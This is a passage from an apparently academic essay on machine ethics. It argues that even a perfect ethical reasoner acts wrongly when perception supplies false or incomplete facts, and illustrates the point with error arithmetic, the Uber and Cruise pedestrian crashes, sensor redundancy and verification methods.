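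Suppose that the Harpy classified signals perfectly. In simplified form, it has two labels, "friendly" and "not friendly". An enemy radar is not friendly whether it is on an anti-aircraft station or a hospital roof, so it gets the correct label in both situations. Any ethical reasoner that received only these labels would have to return the same verdict for both. In the notation used earlier, d(s₁) = d(s₂), so R(d(s₁)) = R(d(s₂)). If the right verdicts V(s₁) and V(s₂) differ, the reasoner is wrong in one of the two situations.

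Adding a predicate for protected buildings would solve the problem for hospitals. But measuring the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the need for one, because it applied its existing labels correctly. A person had to realise that hospitals matter. A vision-language model is less prone to this error because it describes images in ordinary language instead of choosing from a short, fixed list of labels. But its description may still leave out a hospital, and then the reasoner cannot take the hospital into account.

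*Mistakes We Make* (2002), a philosophy dissertation on perceptual failure, divides moral judgement into recognition, deliberation and decision. Missed facts and missing predicates are both failures of recognition. They are hard to detect from inside the system because the reasoner runs normally and returns no objection.

### Rules for noticing

Philosophers knew of this problem long before robots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces it to Aristotle, who thought that no theory could deal completely with every case a person might meet and wrote that "judgment depends on perception". In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), Lawrence Blum makes an argument very close to Briggs's. Blum writes that an agent may reason well, test her principles impartially and deliberate skillfully, but all this "may be for naught" unless she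 recognizes moral situations as such and perceives their character accurately.

The problem is awkward for followers of Kant. His categorical imperative tests maxims, the principles on which people propose to act. As Vaccarino Bremner explains, it can only test a maxim that the agent has already formulated, after picking out the relevant features of the situation. A man's plan will fail the test if he describes it as "getting a loan by a promise I won't keep", but pass if he describes it as "saying a few words to a banker".

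In *Moral Literacy*, the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman (1997) compares moral competence with reading and with music. Someone who can name and date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Likewise, knowing facts is not enough for moral literacy, which is a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge.

Barbara Herman suggested in 1985 that the capacity to notice morally relevant features might consist partly of "rules of moral salience". Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, explains that these rules have the form "x is morally salient", where x is a natural feature such as lying, stealing or helping others. The rules make the agent notice such features. The agent then builds a maxim out of them, tests it and reaches a verdict. In a robot, the corresponding rules would be the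 list of predicates that the interface has to report.

Tsu objects that no such list can be complete. Yellow shoelaces normally have no moral significance, but they matter morally if a man has promised his girlfriend to wear them on a date. Almost any feature can become salient in some context, so the number of salient features is potentially infinite, while a human mind can hold only finitely many rules. Herman could answer that a rule about promises already covers the shoelaces. Tsu replies that a man may be seriously committed to keeping his promises and still fail to notice his laces after a long day's work. If he puts the yellow ones on as soon as his girlfriend reminds him, he was committed to his promise, so having the rule does not guarantee that he will notice what is salient.

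The answer about promises seems to work better for robots than Tsu allows. A program can store the rule "if a promised b to do c, then c matters", with c as a variable, so one rule covers endlessly many promises. The tired man then missed a fact that his rules already covered, and a robot that does not get tired might do better. Many salient features probably derive from general rules in this way, though not all of them need to.

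The robot still can't work out from the rule which remarks are promises. "I'll wear the yellow ones" could be a promise, a prediction or a joke. A designer might add that a promise is a statement of intention, made seriously, to someone who will rely on it. The robot then needs rules for "seriously" and "rely", and those rules will contain terms that need rules too. Kant noticed this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. A rule for applying rules must itself be applied, and he concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but not teach.

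John McDowell later argued in *Virtue and Reason* that a virtuous person's outlook cannot be written down as a set of rules. He opposed a picture in which having a moral outlook seems to require a theory that sets out principles of conduct. Tsu draws on McDowell to argue that rules of salience are not even necessary, because people can perceive what matters through a sensitivity that comes from their form of life.

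In a robot, the regress of rules ends when a trained network turns pixels into a number, because the network needs no further rule to do this. The result may still be wrong. A network trained to detect surrender responds to whatever resembles the examples its trainers labelled "surrendering", and the trainers had to decide whether that label fits a soldier who drops his rifle but keeps walking.

### Is noticing already ethical work?

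That decision looks like an ethical one, though it concerns the training of a classifier. If it is, some of the ethics takes place in the interface. Herman's account also suggests this, since moral literacy includes both acquiring moral knowledge and using it. Van Grunsven follows the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who emphasised that perceiving other people is difficult and takes much moral work.

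Noticing morally relevant facts does not always take moral judgment. A thermal camera that finds a person in a dark building is equally useful to a rescuer and a murderer, and con artists are often good at telling when someone is lonely or frightened. Moral judgment seems to be needed to choose which facts to look for and to decide what counts as, say, surrender or dignity. Once people have settled these questions, finding out whether a concept applies can be an ordinary empirical task. They are easiest to settle in advance for colours and hardest for evaluations, where new cases keep making people reconsider what the concept should cover. The line between interface and reasoner is therefore clearer in the soda-can room than on a battlefield or in a nursing home.

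Even with good perception, a robot still needs to reason about ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that people often face new and perplexing questions for which moral perception is an inadequate guide, such as whether society should enforce surrogate-motherhood contracts. Observing the parties to a contract more closely would do little to answer that question.

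If picking out the salient facts is part of ethical reasoning, Briggs's black box is not a perfect reasoner when it leaves that task to other software. One could expand the box to include choosing which questions to ask about a situation. It would still depend on sensors and records for the answers, so the argument's conclusion would hold, though fewer of the possible errors would occur outside the box.

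### Combatants and civilians

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and combatants who are still fighting from those who are wounded or have surrendered. Sharkey and Suchman doubt that robots can do this. They say that cameras, lasers and infrared sensors may show that something is a human, but not much else. Some laboratory systems of the time could match still faces against a database, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

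Their more basic objection is that no definition of a civilian is adequate for a programmer to turn into a recognition algorithm. The Geneva Convention of 1949 requires "common sense", and the First Additional Protocol of 1977 essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Even a robot that recognised every uniform would fail in wars where many combatants wear none. Sharkey and Suchman accept that within 50 years robots may achieve some limited discrimination in narrow circumstances. They suspect that human-level discrimination, with common sense and a grasp of the whole situation, may be computationally intractable.

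The negative definition of a civilian is perhaps less of an obstacle than they suggest. A program could treat everyone as a civilian unless it had strong evidence otherwise, and the 1977 Protocol requires this presumption in cases of doubt. The ethical governor's threshold for combatants has a similar effect. Deciding what counts as evidence is harder. A man with a rifle beside a road may be guarding his goats or waiting to ambush a patrol, and he may look and behave the same in either case until the patrol arrives. The robot needs to know his intentions, and perhaps also who his friends are and what happened in the village last week.

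Sharkey and Suchman also distinguish an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. Proportionality requires that civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon to minimise the damage around a given target, which the governor's search for the best release point addresses. The hard problem is whether to use force at all, given what the attack would achieve and how the local population would react. Sharkey and Suchman call this a qualitative judgement and want responsible human commanders to make it.

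Arkin agrees that even humans find it hard to determine whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of war, but he expects that robots may eventually do this better than soldiers. He gives his reasons in *A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Robots do not need to protect themselves, so they can act conservatively when identification is uncertain. They may have better sensors than human eyes, and they can combine information from more sources in the time available. They also lack the fear and anger that cloud human judgement.

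Designers could also keep robots free of "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this is believed to have contributed to the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistakenly shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thought ethical software might be usable on the battlefield in a decade or two, that is, between 2027 and 2037.

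The point about self-protection is the strongest of these because it does not require robots to recognise anything better than people do. A robot that holds fire whenever it is unsure should kill fewer civilians even with a mediocre classifier, if it is usually right when it is confident. Better sensors and more sources should reduce wrong values and missed facts, but none of this gives the robot a usable concept of a civilian. Arkin's own list of known difficulties in machine ethics includes the imprecise conditions in ethical rules, which can mean different things in different contexts.

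Sharkey and Suchman accept that humans frequently fail in these assessments but deny that this justifies further automation. They would rather find out under what conditions soldiers' legal and ethical reasoning fails, and improve training and monitoring. Neither side gives measured error rates for soldiers or machines, so we can't tell from their arguments who would make fewer mistakes. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2013, which weakens the remark that sensors can detect little beyond the presence of a human, but it does much less to weaken the objection about definitions.

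### An arbiter with several sources of evidence

Because morally relevant facts are so varied, Dennis and Fisher propose using several methods to detect them. In their architecture, the robot's ordinary control software sends its options to an "ethical arbiter". Several evidential reasoners then assess the options, each built for one ethical feature. One might run a physical simulation to estimate the risk of injury, while another tracks who has learned what to assess privacy. Each converts its findings into logical statements or numbers, and the arbiter weighs these and reports back to the control software. The evidence could include how certain a finding is, how severe the harm would be and how many people it would affect.

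An evidential reasoner may also have to ask questions. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a robot is in the home of someone who smokes. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, but society tries to inform them of the risks. The robot could not reliably learn what the owner knows by watching him, so it might ask whether he knows the dangers and, if he does, let him smoke without interfering from then on.

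This design should make wrong values easier to find, because engineers can test the injury estimates without touching the privacy component. It also gives them a place to add a forgotten feature, though the arbiter receives nothing about that feature until they do. Some ethical decisions are still made outside the arbiter. Whoever builds the privacy component must decide whether telling a daughter about her father's fall breaches his privacy or is a proper use of the information, and a proof that the arbiter is correct would not cover that decision. Dennis and Fisher say that the architecture separates the practical challenges from each other but solves none of them.

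### Ethics sets the test, observation gives the result

Kim and colleagues also divide the work, but they let the ethical principles determine which facts somebody has to find out. They begin with an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. One of their examples is a person who steals a watch from a shop because

- C₁: he would like to have an item on display, and
- C₂: he can get away with stealing it.

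Kim and colleagues then apply a Kantian principle of generalisation: the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone to whom these reasons apply could act in the same way while the reasons still held for him. For theft, the test proposition is roughly "it is possible that everyone steals whenever C₁ and C₂ are true of them, and that C₁ and C₂ are still true of me when I steal". The proposition is false, because shops would install security measures and C₂ would no longer hold. The plan is unethical because ethics requires the proposition to be true and evidence about the world shows that it isn't. To gather such evidence, they suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft were widespread.

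The same method applies to machines. Suppose a driverless ambulance's software switches on the siren whenever this would shorten the journey. The test proposition is that sirens would still speed up ambulances if all of them did this on every trip, emergency or not. If surveys show that most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is probably false and the designers should reject the plan. Machine learning can help establish how people behave without anyone having to assume that whatever people do is right. Kim and colleagues value this because they think systems that learn ethics from human behaviour often derive what ought to be from what is the case.

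The proposal works well for general facts, such as how drivers respond to sirens, which designers can investigate before the ambulance is deployed. It helps less with the particular facts that a robot must establish on the spot. If the designers replace the rejected plan with one that allows the siren only in emergencies, the new plan may pass the test, but the software must then determine whether the patient on board is an emergency. In another example from Kim and colleagues, a driver must decide whether to brake hard for a pedestrian when another car is close behind. Their analysis starts from the predicates "pedestrian b is dashing in front of a's car" and "driver c is closely following a's car", which they wrote themselves and treat as true.

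Someone must also choose the terms in which to state a plan. Kim and colleagues require the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action, so the plan above mentions an item in a shop rather than a watch, because the justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. Someone has to judge what is relevant before applying the test, as Vaccarino Bremner found with Kant's maxims. That judgement is easy in a shop but harder for an ambulance designer, who has to decide whether "emergency" includes a woman in early labour, or a frightened man whose chest pain is probably indigestion.

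## How a wrong input becomes a wrong act

A robot will make mistakes about easy questions, such as the colour of a tower, as well as hard ones, such as whether a frightened man's chest pain is an emergency. Briggs's argument requires only that such mistakes sometimes happen and can lead to a forbidden act. How much harm they do in practice depends on more than the error rate, and the soda-can room is simple enough to calculate that harm with a little arithmetic.

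### A thousand commands

Suppose the room holds one red tower, whose owner is away, and several green towers that belong to the operator. The operator gives 1,000 commands to knock down a tower, and 50 of them concern the red one. The robot's colour sensor is wrong 2% of the time either way, so it reads red as green in 2% of cases and green as red in 2% of cases. The ethical reasoner is perfect. On average, the results are:

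| | Sensor reads "red", robot refuses | Sensor reads "green", robot obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tower (forbidden) | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Green tower (permitted) | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The robot destroys somebody else's tower once and refuses 19 commands that it should have obeyed. All 1,000 times, the reasoner gives the right answer for the colour it receives.

Mistaken refusals are 19 times as common as wrongful destructions because 19 times as many commands concern green towers. They also make up 28% of all refusals (19 out of 68), although the sensor is right 98% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 commands concerned the red tower, about two thirds of the refusals would be mistaken. Any device that detects rare events has this problem, and the false alarms give people a reason to ignore the device or switch it off.

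The table assumes that the operator gives each command once and accepts the answer. An operator who repeats a refused command gives the sensor more chances to err. If the readings are independent, he has a 64% chance of getting the red tower destroyed within 50 attempts, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. If the errors come from a yellow lamp that stays on, repetition makes little difference, because the sensor will probably give the same reading every time.

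### When a verdict needs several facts

Few real ethical rules depend on a single colour. Suppose a verdict depends on five facts, and the robot gets each of them right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all five right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so about one time in ten it works from a partly false description.

A false description doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, though, and the form of the rule affects which mistakes are likely. For example, a rule might forbid knocking down a tower if any of five conditions holds, such as somebody else owning it or a child standing behind it. When none of them holds, the robot will wrongly detect at least one about 10% of the time, so it will refuse about 91 of the 950 permitted commands. But when exactly one condition holds, the robot obeys a forbidden command only if it misses that condition and doesn't wrongly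 detect another, which happens about once in 50 forbidden commands.

When a rule forbids an act only if all five conditions hold, the robot will allow a forbidden act if it misses any one of them, so nearly 5 of the 50 forbidden commands get through. The ethical governor's prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks has this form, with two conditions. People often add conditions to make a prohibition more precise, but each one gives the robot another way to miss a case that the prohibition covers.

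The assumption that the detectors fail independently is convenient but often false, since darkness or fog may affect all five at once. The robot would then get all five facts right more than 90% of the time, but its mistakes would tend to occur together, leaving few correct facts to reveal that something was wrong.

### Tempe, March 2018

The figures above are invented, but driverless cars provide real cases with a detailed record, because their software logs what it detected and what it did. In each of the two accidents described here, the software chose a response that suited the situation it had inferred, and that response harmed someone in the actual situation. Neither car had an ethical reasoner, so neither accident is a case of a correct ethical reasoner approving a forbidden act. But an ethical reasoner that received the same description could have failed in the same way.

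On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs what the software did, second by second.

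The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally continues along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

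The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected the woman. These are the main changes that followed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
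| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Most of these predictions were reasonable for the label. A bicycle in the next lane usually travels along that lane, and a car can safely pass it. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but the constant relabelling may have done more damage than any one wrong label. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it relabelled her. The NTSB adds that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, though it could sometimes predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

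By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly determined that something was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the permitted level of braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that case, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, and it ruled out braking hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

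Better perception in that final second would not have changed this response, because Uber had chosen it in advance. The crash therefore involved a bad rule as well as bad inputs. Uber later changed both, so that its software kept an object's previous positions when the label changed and braked as hard as it was allowed to even when it couldn't avoid the collision. The NTSB, however, identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

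### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, knocking her into the next lane, and fled. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was driving in that lane. It braked a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

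Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent, part of an investigation the company had commissioned. According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the software, which had located the woman inaccurately at the moment of impact, wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The software therefore directed the car to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after another car scrapes the door, since a car standing in traffic is a hazard, but it is a terrible response when a person is under the car.

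The software had made a second mistake. The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it had no need to pull over any further. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. If the software had avoided either mistake, the car would probably have stayed where it was and not caused this harm.

In the last two seconds before the impact, Cruise's software classified the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently. Exponent says that this error did not contribute to the second movement, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, the predicted path changed when the label changed. Cruise's designers had made the collision response independent of the pedestrian label, which protected the car against mistakes about what it had hit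 but not against mistakes about where the object was.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car had plenty of evidence that a woman was underneath it. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera throughout, and one wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software never recognised that a person was there. The car stopped only because the spinning wheel put it into a degraded mode, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Koopman recommends assuming that the investigation presents the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. If anything, this makes the investigation's account of the root cause more credible, because it places the fault in Cruise's own software. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over the same fault. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise said that after a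 crash with a pedestrian positioned low on the ground, the collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay still.

In both accidents, the software lost information it already had. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions. Cruise's had tracked a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds, including when the other car hit her, but it lost track of her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her and then tracked her only intermittently. Koopman says that the car acted in a way consistent with "forgetting" her. A rule that people do not vanish might have helped in either case, but it is not obvious that a better camera would have.

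The accidents show that errors of this kind happen outside thought experiments and can be serious, but two cases are too few to show how common they are. Cruise said the pedestrian injury in its accident was the first involving one of its cars in over five million miles of driving.

### Certainty thresholds

The robot in the soda-can room treats every "green" reading as the truth. It could take into account that some are false. After a green reading, the chance that the tower is really the forbidden one is 1 in 932. Let D be the badness of a wrongful destruction and R the badness of a needless refusal, and suppose that stopping to ask the operator costs as much as refusing. If p is the chance that the act is forbidden, the robot should ask first when

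p × D > (1 − p) × R.

With p = 1/932, asking is worthwhile only if D is more than 931 times R. That is probably not the case for a tower of soda cans, but it might be if the tower contained somebody's grandmother's ashes.

The ratio is so high because the sensor reports only a colour, so the robot must treat all 932 green readings alike. A sensor that also reported the certainty of each reading could lower this ratio. Suppose it marked 30 of the green readings as doubtful, including the one false one. The robot could then ask only in those 30 cases, and asking would be right whenever a destruction is more than 29 times as bad as a refusal. The threshold τ in the ethical governor similarly blocks an attack when the certainty λ is too low.

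One could go further and argue that a perfect ethical reasoner would do this calculation itself, using probabilities instead of bare facts and allowing for the chance that its inputs are wrong. This is a good but limited reply to Briggs. A rule against moving a car after a collision until someone has located every nearby person would have kept the Cruise taxi still, without requiring the software to classify the collision correctly. Koopman suggests a very similar rule.

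But the probabilities also come from the interface and can be wrong. The figure of 1 in 932 is correct only if 5% of commands concern the red tower and the sensor is wrong 2% of the time. If a yellow lamp raises the error rate to 10% either way, the chance that a "green" tower is forbidden becomes 5 in 860, or 1 in 172. The robot should then ask whenever a destruction is more than 171 times as bad as a refusal. A robot that still uses 1 in 932 will go ahead in many cases where it should ask, even though its reasoning contains no mistake. The rule about collisions has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the software must still detect that a collision has occurred.

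Caution also has risks. The designers of Uber's car delayed emergency braking for a second because they worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. Sudden braking on a busy road is itself dangerous. Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms, as the earlier calculation about refusals showed. The designers dealt with this problem by relying on the person in the driver's seat.

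### Asking a human

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the operator had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked that way for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before the impact.

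The car was also slow to alert the driver. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not sound a warning until one second later, which left her 0.2 seconds to react. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The NTSB calls the employee's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Blaming only her carelessness would therefore be too simple. She had completed the same route 73 times with the automated system driving. The soda-can robot would encourage a similar habit if it asked about every green tower. Its operator would have to answer 932 questions, and "yes, go ahead" would be the right answer to 931 of them. An honest operator might soon stop looking at the towers before answering. Asking only in doubtful cases would help, but the robot would again have to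 be able to tell which cases are doubtful.

In San Francisco, Cruise had remote contractors in Arizona who could see and hear through the car's cameras and microphones. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the woman, because it had started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified, even though residents and officials had complained about Cruise cars that stood still and blocked traffic. He can imagine how such complaints might have influenced the design.

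Here the case for asking seems overwhelming. The car was stationary, so waiting a minute would have caused other drivers some inconvenience. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The ratio is made up, but it is hard to think of a plausible one that would have justified moving. The car in Tempe could not wait for an answer, because at 44 mph it was travelling about 65 feet every second.

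A human's answer is another input that can be wrong, because people also make mistakes when they report what they have seen. One of Cruise's remote operators saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" of the car, according to notes from a later interview with a colleague. Yet the company at first rated the crash as a minor collision, based on the remote assistance team's description.

### Redundant sensing

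A robot can check one sensor against another instead of asking a person. Suppose the soda-can robot has two colour sensors, each wrong 2% of the time and independent of the other, and it knocks down a tower only if both read "green". Both will misread a red tower with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the expected number of towers wrongly destroyed in 50 forbidden commands falls from 1 to 0.02. But either sensor can now block a permitted command, so mistaken refusals rise from 19 to about 38.

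With three sensors the robot can follow the majority, which reduces both kinds of error:

| Arrangement | Wrongful destructions | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 19 |
| Two independent sensors, both must read "green" | 0.02 | 38 |
| Three independent sensors, majority decides | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Two sensors that always err together | 1 | 19 |

The last row shows how much the benefit of a second sensor depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. If a yellow lamp misleads both sensors every time it misleads one, the second sensor adds nothing. Even if a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's errors, the expected number of destructions with two sensors is about 0.12, nearly six times what it would be if the errors were independent.

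Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, apply this idea to driving. They first ask what should count as a sensing error, and their answer improves on simply counting false statements. Let s be the true situation, x the raw sensor and map data, and ŝ(x) the situation that the software infers from x. The car's policy π picks the action with the highest quality Q. For the comfort of the ride, they call the sensing system accurate to within ε if

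Q(s, π(ŝ(x))) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε.

The action the car chooses based on its inferred situation must be nearly as good, in the real situation, as the action it would have chosen had it known the truth. The system may fail this test with a small probability δ, and designers can set different values of δ for mild, medium and gross mistakes. By this measure, confusing two towers that both belong to the operator does not make the car's action any worse.

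The same test would suit an ethical reasoner, with Q as a ranking of acts from best to worst. It would show which input errors change the verdict and how much they matter. It would not reveal a missing predicate, such as the Harpy's lack of one for hospitals, because the definition describes the true situation s in the same vocabulary as the inferred one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' list of four kinds of sensing error also leaves out missing predicates. The four are failing to detect an object, reporting a "ghost" that isn't there, measuring an object's position or speed wrongly, and misreading its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

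For safety, they consider misses and ghosts that could lead to an accident. Such errors must be extremely rare, and they calculate that checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. Cruise's five million miles, at an average of 20 mph, would amount to 250,000 hours. They therefore propose building the sensing system from three subsystems and taking a majority vote. If each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are fully independent, at least two will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each subsystem separately in far fewer hours.

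The difficulty now lies in showing that the subsystems fail independently. Engineers can give reasons to expect this, for instance that radar works in the dark and cameras do not depend on how an object reflects radio waves. But to confirm it directly at this level, they would have to observe how often two subsystems fail together, and joint failures are too rare to observe.

Several sensors may also provide less redundancy than they seem to. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that driverless cars traditionally combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, into a single model of the world. The fields of view overlap, but no part of the system can produce a reliable model alone, so the parts are not independent. The paper recommends two complete sensing channels, either of which could drive the car safely. The car in Tempe had eleven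 cameras, eight radars and a lidar on its roof, and reported no sensor failures on the trip. All of them fed a single classification and prediction process, which discarded the woman's earlier positions.

The car did have something close to an independent second channel. Volvo had fitted its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the result suggests that a much simpler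 system could have prevented the death, provided it did not share the errors of Uber's system. Uber made Volvo's braking available again after the crash.

### Verifying the whole loop

The proofs described earlier covered the ethical reasoner but not its inputs. Some researchers now try to verify the whole loop, in which a vehicle senses, decides, moves and senses again. Because nobody can write down what a neural network will output for every possible image, these researchers measure how often or how far the network errs, and use a model of those errors in its place. Unlike the guarantee for ETHAN, the resulting guarantee can hold even when some inputs are false, provided the errors follow the measured pattern.

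Many errors do no harm, so it makes sense to study the loop. Suppose a car approaching a pedestrian has five chances to detect her before it is too late to brake, and misses her 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, it will miss her all five times with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the misses always come from her dark coat, which looks the same in every image, the probability is 1 in 5. The 20% miss rate is the same in both cases, so the model also has to describe how likely one error is to follow another as the car moves.

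One approach suits facts that come as measurements. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes the output of perception at step k as

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ,

where xₖ is the state of the system, g(xₖ) is the true value of something the controller needs, such as the car's position in its lane, and vₖ is the perception error. To bound vₖ, it uses conformal prediction. In its basic form, this means running the software on examples whose true values are known and finding a bound large enough to cover, say, 95% of the errors. The bound can differ from one state to another, so a car might have a tight bound near a landmark and a loose one far away. The method then computes every state that the system could reach within a fixed time if the errors stay within their bounds. If none of these states is a collision, the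 system is safe for that time with the stated probability.

Other facts are closer to yes or no, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) use ranges of probabilities to model systems that detect such facts. For example, a model might give the detector a 3% to 7% chance of missing an obstacle at a given distance, and the checker would then look for the worst outcome that these ranges allow. They prove that their models are conservative, meaning they should not make the system look safer than it is. They tested the method on automatic braking, with a made-up detector and with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in a driving simulator.

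This seems the best reply to Briggs, because it accepts his premise that descriptions are fallible and calculates the consequences. It is weaker in new surroundings, since a bound measured on sunny days is of little use in snow. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by building a separate error model for each environmental condition from sensor readings collected beforehand. Engineers can then combine the models to analyse a journey that passes from one condition to another, but they still have to list the conditions and collect data in each.

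*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution. It builds the error model from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee, and then validates the guarantee offline in the setting where the system will be deployed. This validation could show that a guarantee from one city does not hold in another before anyone relies on it there. But it needs data from the new setting, and those data may also lack a rare situation.

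The accidents suggest how serious this limitation is. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but it may never have encountered someone pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark. The situation after the San Francisco collision must have been rarer still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing their sensing system on recordings of many human drivers, assuming that any reasonable driving policy has only a minor effect on the situations a car meets. That assumption is plausible for ordinary traffic, but recordings of normal driving will contain almost no cases of a car pulling over with a person underneath, and in San Francisco the car's own response made the situation much worse.

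To measure an error model, engineers also need correct answers to compare with the software's output. They can check a car's position in its lane with a more accurate instrument, and the ownership of a tower by asking the owners. For surrender or dignity, they would have to rely on people's judgement. An error rate of 2% would then mean that the software disagreed with its labellers 2% of the time, and any mistakes the labellers made would carry over into a proof based on that figure.

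## Foreseeing what an action will do

A robot could get every fact about the present right and still do wrong, because ethical rules often concern what an action will cause. The rule in the soda-can room has two predicates. One is whether the operator owns a tower, which the robot can look up. The other is whether an action will knock the tower down, which the robot has to predict from what it knows about towers, wheels and floors, because no sensor can measure a future event.

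### The bomb on the wagon

In *Cognitive Wheels*, an introduction to the frame problem, the philosopher Dennett uses a story about three robots to explain why such predictions are hard to program. The first robot, R1, has a spare battery in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

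The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Its successor, R2D1, identifies irrelevant implications and ignores them. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of them to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

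All of R1's beliefs about the room were true. A better camera would not have helped it, and neither would a second one.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" for a difficulty with programs that describe the world in logic. Such a program also needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged, such as "turning left does not change who owns the red tower". With 20 actions and 100 properties, this could take up to 2,000 statements. Dennett uses the term for the broader difficulty of planning in real time with a large store of knowledge. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context.

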